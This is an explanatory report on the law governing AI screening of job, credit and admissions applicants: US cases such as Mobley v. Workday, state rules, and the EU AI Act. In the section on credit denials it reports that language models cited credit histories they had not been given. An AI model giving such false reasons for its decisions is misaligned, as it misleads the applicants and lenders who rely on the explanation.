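Few applicants have sued over AI screening, partly because many never learn that software assessed them, according to experts cited in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). An employer or lender remains responsible for its decisions even if it bought the software that made them. The main question in *Mobley v. Workday* is whether the software's maker is also liable. Disclosure rules depend on the type of decision and the place. Lenders nationwide must explain a denial, while most rules on AI in hiring come from a few states and New York City.

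### The case against Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to receive and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's tools and got none (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). Some rejections allegedly arrived within hours. His résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and the plaintiffs argue that the software could have treated this as a sign of his race. Karvonen and Marks found that an affiliation with Morehouse could change a language model's decision, although in their test it helped the applicant.

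Workday was not the employer Mobley had applied to in any of these cases, so he needed another reason to hold it liable. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But she accepted that it could be the employers' "agent", since the employers had plausibly given it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). The EEOC had supported the agent theory. Seyfarth attributes the ruling partly to the court's wish to avoid loopholes that would let a company take over much of an employer's screening without being answerable for it.

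The ruling relied heavily on how much of the decision Workday's software had allegedly automated. If an employer wrote the instructions and chose the cutoff itself, the developer of a general-purpose chatbot could argue that it had not taken over any hiring function, and Lin's rulings do not settle whether that argument would succeed.

Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, so the case rests on disparate impact. In May 2025, she gave preliminary approval to a nationwide *collective* of applicants aged 40 or over, which people must choose to join. At this stage, the applicants only had to point to a common policy, the use of Workday's system to "score, sort, rank, or screen" them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Workday objected that the group could include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied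 that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that defendants usually ask the court to break up a collective after both sides have exchanged evidence, and the court then examines it more strictly.

Workday next argued that job applicants can't bring disparate-impact claims under the age discrimination law, as two federal appeals courts had held. It also cited Congress's failed attempts to amend the law to cover applicants, and a 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended courts' duty to defer to agencies such as the EEOC. Lin rejected these arguments on 6 March 2026. An earlier decision by her own court hadn't relied on deference when it included applicants, and she found the EEOC's longstanding view persuasive, as HR Dive (2026) reports. The two appeals courts cover other parts of the country, so their decisions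 don't bind her, but a higher court could agree with them.

By then, the plaintiffs had added claims under California's employment discrimination law. On 22 June 2026, Lin ruled that this law could cover applicants for jobs in other states, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Lin also held that an agent is directly liable for its own part in the hiring process, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. This rejected Workday's argument that it could be liable only if its customers were. The ruling could affect other companies that develop hiring tools in California.

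Lin also let one plaintiff, a cancer survivor with asthma, claim that the tools treat medical leave and gaps in employment as proxies for poor health. A language model can detect the same gaps in a résumé. Lin dismissed a claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

### What the plaintiffs still have to prove

On 14 September 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to let the case proceed as a class action. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to dissolve the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

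The plaintiffs challenge three features of Workday's software. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters to consider. Workday says that two different companies built them using different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. These tools are not simply general language models, so tests of ChatGPT or Claude are weak evidence about them, and a verdict on the tools would not show whether a chatbot discriminates.

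Workday denies the claims, saying that its customers make every hiring decision and that its AI evaluates only qualifications, not "protected traits like race, age, or disability". The second point is a good defense against a claim of disparate treatment but not against one of disparate impact.

In recent filings, Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people in the collective. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs had obtained did not include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. Without ages, it is hard to see how the plaintiffs could show that the tools rejected older applicants more often.

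Workday also argues, less convincingly, that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and the nearly 500 that had not. According to the plaintiffs, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made about 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. Most applicants would therefore report rejections from both sets of employers whether or not the tools were biased. It would be better to compare the gap between older and younger applicants' selection rates in each set of employers.

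Workday's own bias tests might help answer the question, but the plaintiffs may never see them. On 28 May 2026, a magistrate judge held that attorney-client privilege may protect testing data that the company prepared at its lawyers' direction, according to Epstein Becker Green (2026). The privilege does not cover the underlying facts about how the tools performed, so the plaintiffs may have to run the analysis themselves.

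### Hiring scores as credit reports

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, two applicants in California, sued Eightfold on different grounds in January 2026. They argue that Eightfold is a *consumer reporting agency*, a company that compiles reports on people for others to use, as credit bureaus do. They do not have to prove bias, so their suit could succeed even though Eightfold's own researchers had reported that its Match Score treated racial groups nearly equally.

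The Fair Credit Reporting Act has regulated such agencies since 1970. Before an employer uses a report from one, the applicant must authorise it. An employer that intends to reject someone because of the report must warn them and give them a copy, and the applicant can dispute mistakes. The plaintiffs say they had none of these protections.

The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold gathered social media profiles, location data and records of internet activity, then scored applicants from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success". Low scores allegedly eliminated applicants before anyone read their applications, according to AI Law Wiki's *Kistler v Eightfold AI Inc*. The case is more relevant to language models than Mobley's because the plaintiffs allege that a proprietary large language model produces the reports on applicants, according to *Lawsuit Claims Eightfold AI Unlawfully Collects Job Applicants'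 Data*.

Eightfold replies that it is a software company and that the law does not cover every program that handles consumer information. It denies compiling dossiers from third-party sources or selling reports, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). The source of the data could therefore be very important, because Eightfold would look less like a credit bureau if it scored only what applicants and employers had supplied.

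The CFPB said in 2024 that the Act covers algorithmic scores of workers, but it withdrew that guidance in 2025, which leaves the court to interpret the Act. On 4 August 2026, a judge heard arguments on Eightfold's request to dismiss the case, and no ruling had been reported by early December.

According to National Law Review, the Act allows damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, so one violation for each of a million applicants would cost between $100 million and $1 billion. A victory for the plaintiffs would also let applicants inspect and correct what such companies hold about them. It would probably help someone less if their employer had pasted their résumé into a chatbot, since no outside company would have compiled a file on them.

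### Reasons for denying credit

Rejected borrowers already have a right to an explanation. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that denies credit must give its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. Regulation B requires the lender to give the principal reasons, and it can't just cite its internal policies or say that the applicant's score was too low. According to the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The CFPB's 2026 rule on disparate impact did not remove the duty to give reasons, which comes from the Act itself.

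A language model can write a plausible list of reasons for any denial, but those reasons may not be what produced the decision. In the mortgage tests by Agarwal and colleagues, models cited credit histories they had not been given. A lender that passed on such a reason would be giving the applicant a false explanation, and listing the reason as "other" would not be specific enough.

A lender could check a model's stated reason for a denial by changing that fact in the application and running it again. If the model denied a loan because of high debt, it should approve the same application once the debt is low enough. If it still denies the application, debt was at most part of the reason. Checking a reason is much easier with a conventional credit score, because the lender can calculate how many points the applicant lost for each item.

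State officials also enforce these duties. In July 2025, Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. Her office alleged that Earnest's underwriting model used the average loan default rate at the applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. It also alleged that the company had not tested its models for such effects and had given inaccurate reasons for denials.

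### New York City's published audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to automated tools for hiring and promotion. Employers must obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and give candidates ten business days' notice before using the tool (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*).

The published results consist mainly of impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores instead of a yes or no, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although rejected applicants could use that result as evidence in a lawsuit. The audits don't have to cover age or disability, so they would provide no evidence on Mobley's age claim.

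The median can also hide a disparity among the top scorers. Suppose two equally large groups have normally distributed scores, with the same spread, and the second group averages 0.2 standard deviations lower. About 54% of the first group and 46% of the second would score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviewed only the top 5% of all applicants, it would interview about 6.0% of the first group and 4.0% of the second, a ratio of 0.66. The audit would show a ratio above four-fifths, even though the ratio for interviews was well below it.

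Lucas Wright of Cornell University and colleagues checked 391 employers in the law's first months and found audits from only 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and an employer can decide for itself that its recruiters still have enough discretion for the law not to apply. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an employer that published nothing broke the law, decided that it did not apply or never used such a tool.

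Enforcement was weak at first. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the city's approach "ineffective" and criticised misdirected complaints and superficial reviews. Mills reports that the city began proactive investigations in January 2026 and has since issued its first real fines, but does not name any employer that paid one. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

### Colorado's narrower law

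In 2024, Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI, which would have required companies to take precautions against discrimination. After objections from industry and a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI, the state replaced the law in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers education, employment and lending, among other areas.

| Subject | 2024 Act | SB 26-189 |
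|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care against foreseeable discrimination | No separate duty, but other discrimination laws still apply |
| Internal checks | Risk management programme and yearly impact assessments | Neither required |
| Before the decision | Tell people that the system will be used | Tell people, which a prominent public notice can do |
| After a rejection | Give reasons, with a chance to correct data and appeal | Explain the decision and the system's role within 30 days, with a chance to correct data and request human review |

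Under the new law, applicants therefore learn more about individual decisions than about whether the system treats groups fairly, and companies do not have to check for gaps in selection between groups.

The duties apply when a tool "materially influences" a decision, for example by ranking applicants. They do not apply to tools that only summarise or organise information for human review, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). That exception could matter a great deal for language models, because an employer could have a model summarise every résumé and argue that the recruiters made the decisions, even if the summaries described men and women differently.

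The standard for human review is more demanding. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overrule the system, must consider the primary evidence, and must not simply defer to the output. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, most participants who followed a biased AI would probably not have met this standard. But a company has to offer the review only where it is "commercially reasonable". Applicants can have false data corrected, but not the score or prediction the system produced.

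Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce SB 26-189, so applicants can't sue under it. Until 2030, a company usually gets 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement begins. If someone sues under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, courts will divide liability between the tool's developer and its user according to their share of the fault. A developer generally isn't liable if the user ignored the tool's intended purpose, and neither side can use a contract to shift its liability for discrimination to the other.

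Enforcement may not begin on the start date. The Colorado Attorney General (2026) took comments on draft rules until 26 October, and no final version had appeared by early December. In xAI's lawsuit, the court has barred the attorney general from enforcing the 2024 Act or its replacement until at least 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to block the law. xAI does not have to file that request until 28 days after the rules are final.

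### Illinois, California and other states

Since January 2026, Illinois employers have had to tell applicants and employees when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and firing. The same law bars employers from using AI in ways that result in discrimination and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected characteristics. It is unclear how much detail the notice must include. In May 2026, the state proposed requiring employers to disclose the product's name, developer and purpose, and the kinds of personal data it collects, but withdrew the proposal less than three weeks later.

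Since October 2025, California's employment discrimination rules have explicitly covered automated systems, including those that only "facilitate" a decision. A tool that summarises or recommends could therefore be covered even if a person makes the decision. State agencies investigating a complaint may consider whether the company tested the system for bias, which gives employers a reason to test. But an employer that wants credit for its results would presumably have to disclose them, which is hard to reconcile with claiming privilege, as Workday did.

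California's privacy regulator has added separate rules that take effect on 1 January 2027. Businesses that let technology replace human judgement in significant decisions, including hiring, will have to disclose this and either let people opt out or document why an exception applies. An employer with a nominal human reviewer may claim that the rules don't cover it.

Connecticut will require similar notices from October 2027, and employers there will not be able to defend against a discrimination claim by blaming the software. By contrast, Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, prohibits only intentional discrimination. According to Mills, attorneys general from 14 states declared on 17 September 2026 that they still consider disparate-impact liability lawful and enforceable.

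### Federal attempts to override state laws

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws that his administration considers excessive. The order can't repeal those laws, so it relies on lawsuits, funding conditions and proposals to Congress. The Justice Department set up a task force to bring the lawsuits in January 2026 and joined xAI's case against Colorado in April. By September, the task force had not started a case of its own, according to Epstein Becker Green.

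In March, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". A narrower bipartisan draft bill, released in June, would stop states for three years from regulating the development of AI models but let them keep regulating how employers and others use AI. The law firm Epstein Becker Green expects the hiring rules in New York City, Illinois, California, Colorado and Connecticut to survive if Congress passes that version.

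## What does the EU AI Act require?

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) regulates AI mainly by what people use it for. It bans a few uses, attaches extensive duties to a list of high-risk ones and leaves most others largely alone. The high-risk list includes judging job applicants, borrowers and prospective students. The Act allows these uses but governs how organisations build, test and supervise the systems. It sets no maximum selection gap or minimum impact ratio. A law adopted in July 2026 postponed the duties for all three uses until 2 December 2027, so for now applicants depend mostly on older data protection and equality laws.

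Most duties fall on either the *provider*, which develops a system and markets or uses it under its own name, or the *deployer*, which uses it in its work. The Act also covers providers and deployers based outside the EU if someone uses the system's output in the EU, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. For example, a company in Chicago that uses an AI system to screen applicants for its Paris office would have to comply.

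### Three entries on the high-risk list

The list, called Annex III, has one entry for each of the three settings. The education entry covers systems that “determine access or admission” to institutions at all levels or assign people to them. The recruitment entry includes systems used to place targeted job advertisements, “to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate ...” (European Union, 2024). According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, the employment rules protect freelancers and platform workers as well as employees under draft official guidelines.

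The credit entry covers systems used “to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score”, except those used to detect financial fraud. A model that only looks for forged payslips would therefore avoid the high-risk rules, even though a false alarm, like a low score, can end an application. The exception would not apply if the model also estimated whether the borrower would repay. The entry also excludes loans to companies. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), this holds even when a bank assesses an owner who is backing the company's loan.

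### The exemption for minor tasks

A system used for one of these purposes can still avoid high-risk status if it performs only a minor task. Article 6(3) of the Act describes four kinds. The examples below come from the draft guidelines and the European Commission's *Employment* page.

| Kind of task | Example |
|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Scheduling interviews, or sorting university applications by level of study |
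| Improving finished human work | Flagging errors in a completed document |
| Detecting patterns in past human decisions | Checking an admissions committee's completed decisions for inconsistencies |
| Preparing for an assessment | Translating the documents in an application |

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, economic situation or reliability. Scoring a CV and estimating a borrower's risk are both profiling. Under the draft guidelines, even a tool that checks hiring decisions for consistency loses the exemption if it evaluates the recruiters who made them.

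Adding a human reviewer does not remove a system's high-risk status because, according to the European Commission, the review does not change the system's purpose. A model like Virginia Tech's, which scores essays only to check a human reader's score, would probably be high-risk in the EU. A company also cannot avoid high-risk status by splitting a ranking tool into parts that look harmless, because the Commission would treat several cooperating AI agents as one system if their combined output materially influenced the decision.

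Summaries are harder to classify. In the Commission's examples, copying information from CVs into a searchable database is exempt, but labelling material "useful" or "less useful" is not a narrow procedural task. A language model that summarises a CV may both copy information, such as the applicant's degrees, and evaluate the applicant, for example by describing their experience as thin.

Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify. They must document their reasoning before they market the system and register it in an EU database.

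### When an employer asks a chatbot to rank CVs

An employer who pastes 200 CVs into a general chatbot and asks for the ten best is using it for a high-risk purpose. Ranking applicants is one of the uses the Act lists, and no exemption applies because the ranking involves profiling. The Commission's examples of high-risk tools include one that produces lists such as “top 5 candidates”, even though recruiters can override them.

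It is less clear who has the provider's duties. That depends on the system's *intended purpose*, which the Act determines from the developer's instructions, advertising and technical documents. Under the European Commission's draft, this purpose includes high-risk uses such as hiring if the developer presents its chatbot as suitable for almost anything. The developer would then be the provider of a high-risk system, and the employer only a deployer. DLA Piper (2026) calls this effectively a presumption and thinks it may be hard to overcome. Forbidding recruitment in the terms of service would not be enough if the marketing promoted that use.

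If the developer instead clearly rules out recruitment in all its materials, the chatbot is not high-risk as sold. But under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, so an employer that used this chatbot to rank CVs anyway could become the provider. Because the developer ruled out such a change, it would not have to hand over its documentation. An employer that only wrote a prompt could therefore owe evidence about a model whose training it knows nothing about. Another paragraph of Article 25 requires suppliers of models used in high-risk systems to agree in writing on the information the provider needs, but it is unclear how that applies to a developer that has forbidden the use.

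It is also unclear whether typing an instruction modifies a system's purpose. The Act has a distinct concept of “reasonably foreseeable misuse”, so the employer could argue that it had only misused the chatbot. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. An employer that builds its own screening tool on a developer's model, with standing instructions and a cutoff, more clearly fits the definition of a provider, because it has developed a system and put it into service for its own use.

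### What providers must do

From December 2027, the provider of a high-risk system will have six main technical duties:

1. It must identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them throughout the system's life.
2. It must use relevant and sufficiently representative data for training and testing, and examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination.
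3. It must write technical documentation that lets authorities check compliance. Smaller companies can use a simplified form.
4. It must build the system to log events automatically, so that someone can later trace what happened.
5. It must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state that level in the instructions.
6. It must design the system so that a person can understand its limits, resist relying on it too much and override it, which experiments suggest reviewers often fail to do.

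The Act's data rules are difficult for a company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's language model, because it usually can't inspect the model's training data. If developers don't train a model, the rules apply only to their testing data. A company that has only written a prompt might argue that this exception covers it, although someone else trained the underlying model.

The accuracy duty goes further than US employment law because it applies even without a disparate impact. A provider could be in breach if its model often failed to pick the better candidate, even if the model treated every group alike. But the Act doesn't specify a required level of accuracy, so a provider has considerable room to argue that its model's level is appropriate.

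Providers of hiring, credit and admissions systems assess their own compliance. Of the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems sometimes need an outside assessor. A breach of the main duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

### What deployers must do

Employers, lenders and universities that use a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how it performs and keep its logs for at least six months. They must assign people with the necessary training and authority to oversee it. They must also tell applicants that they are using it. Employers must inform existing staff and their representatives before using such a system on those staff.

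Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment before they first use a system. The assessment must describe who the system will affect, how it could harm them, how people will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong. Smuha's *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* (2025) explains that the duty covers public authorities and anyone who uses AI to evaluate creditworthiness. A bank and a public university would therefore need an assessment, but most private employers would not, even though researchers have often found bias in hiring.

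Article 86 gives a rejected applicant the right to an explanation from the deployer if the decision significantly affects them and they believe it has harmed their fundamental rights, health or safety. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. It would not show how the system treats other groups, but national equality bodies can help with that because they can obtain the system's documentation through the authority that supervises the system.

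### Why the duties start sixteen months late

These duties were to begin on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, they begin in August 2028.

Lawmakers gave two practical reasons: many countries had been slow to set up enforcement authorities, and the technical standards were not ready. The law presumes that a provider that follows these *harmonised standards* has met the corresponding requirements. Without them, each provider has to work out for itself what “sufficiently representative” data or “appropriate” accuracy means, which is hardest for small companies.

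The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards were behind schedule. The Commission requested them in May 2023 for April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025, and the standards bodies missed both dates. One standard, on quality management (how a provider organises its work), appeared in October 2026, while the others, including those on data and bias, were still in development. *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (datalawgy, 2026) notes that the Commission also missed its own deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on high-risk systems, releasing only a draft that spring and taking comments until 23 June. Even the final guidelines will not bind the courts.

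In a joint opinion of January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities supported simpler rules but raised concerns about delaying protections while AI develops so quickly. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, opposed the wider package that includes the delay as a retreat on fundamental rights.

Missing standards are a convincing reason to delay duties such as testing data for bias. They are a much weaker reason to delay the duty to tell applicants that an AI system is assessing them, which needs no technical standard. Lawmakers did not postpone Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, but they did postpone the rule that makes these systems high-risk, so the right probably has no effect before December 2027. That date may also change, because companies will have the same case for another delay if the remaining standards are late again.

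The rules don't apply to a system already on the market before 2 December 2027 until its design changes significantly, and its provider can keep selling identical copies. This gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline. The loophole may be narrower for language models. Facchini found that developers replace them quickly, and changing the model inside a hiring tool would plausibly count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

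### Using sensitive data to look for bias

An employer that wants to compare selection rates by ethnicity needs to know its applicants' ethnicity. The GDPR generally forbids processing such data, along with data on religion, health and sexual orientation. Data on sex and age do not have this special protection, so organisations can test for gaps by sex or age more easily.

The original AI Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. Since July 2026, Article 4a has extended this permission to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. An employer can now use such data to test whether a screening tool it has bought is biased. The processing must be strictly necessary to detect or correct bias, and the organisation must restrict access to the data, delete it afterwards and record why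 other data would not have been enough.

The last condition could cause disputes because "other data" includes synthetic data. A paired test with invented CVs needs no sensitive information, so a regulator might ask why the employer did not run one. The employer could reasonably answer that a paired test can miss disparate impact. Article 4a also bars other parties from accessing the data, which may make it difficult to hire an independent auditor, and it does not require deployers to test for bias.

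### What already applies

Several other parts of the Act are already in force.

| Since | Rule |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, including emotion recognition at work and in education |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 27 July 2026 | Wider permission to use sensitive data to detect bias |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system such as a chatbot |

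The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists emotion recognition in workplaces and education institutions among nine banned practices. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the bans treat recruitment as part of the workplace. Only medical and safety uses are exempt. A video interview tool that rates an applicant's enthusiasm from their face or voice is therefore illegal. But the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, so a language model may still infer enthusiasm from the wording of a cover letter.

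Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) stresses that the delay did not affect the transparency rules, which include the duty to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. That duty would cover an AI that interviews applicants, but not a model that only reads their CVs.

### Automated decisions and the SCHUFA ruling

Since 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble cites as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person contest the decision and have a human review it.

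Splitting the score and the decision between two companies doesn't always avoid Article 22 of the GDPR. The EU's Court of Justice held in December 2023 that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit bureau whose scores banks used to decide on loans. A rejected borrower asked how SCHUFA had calculated their score, and it gave only general information because it considered the details a trade secret. The court rejected SCHUFA's argument that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

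The ruling could also apply to companies that score job applicants. If employers almost always reject people with low scores, the company that supplies the scores may legally be the one making the decision, even though a recruiter formally confirms each rejection. National courts decide how heavily an employer must rely on a score for this to apply.

In a second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court explained what applicants are entitled to know. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that uses a language model could find out how the result would change by rerunning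 the applicant's file with one fact changed.

### Indirect discrimination

EU law calls disparate impact *indirect discrimination*. It is unlawful unless the criterion or practice behind it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. In *Bilka* (1986), the Court of Justice applied this approach to a German department store that restricted pensions for part-time workers, most of whom were women. An employer whose model marked people down for gaps in employment would have to justify that practice in the same way. The necessity requirement is stricter than the test the US Justice Department now favours, which is a rational link to a business purpose.

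Protection against discrimination varies by setting. EU directives forbid racial discrimination in work, education and services such as credit. They forbid discrimination by age, disability, religion and sexual orientation only in work and vocational training, though many countries' own laws go further. New EU rules on consumer credit, which do not cover mortgages, began to apply on 20 November 2026. They forbid lenders to discriminate on any ground listed in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including age and disability. They also give borrowers a right to an explanation and human review whenever a lender uses automated processing in assessing their creditworthiness.

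If an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the burden of proof shifts to the employer, but those facts are hard to get. In *Meister* (2012), a company twice rejected a Russian-born engineer for a job she was qualified to do, and she wanted to know whom it had hired. The Court held that EU law gave her no right to find out, but that a company's refusal to disclose any information could count towards a presumption of discrimination. An employer that refuses to reveal anything about how its screening model treats different groups could face the same inference.
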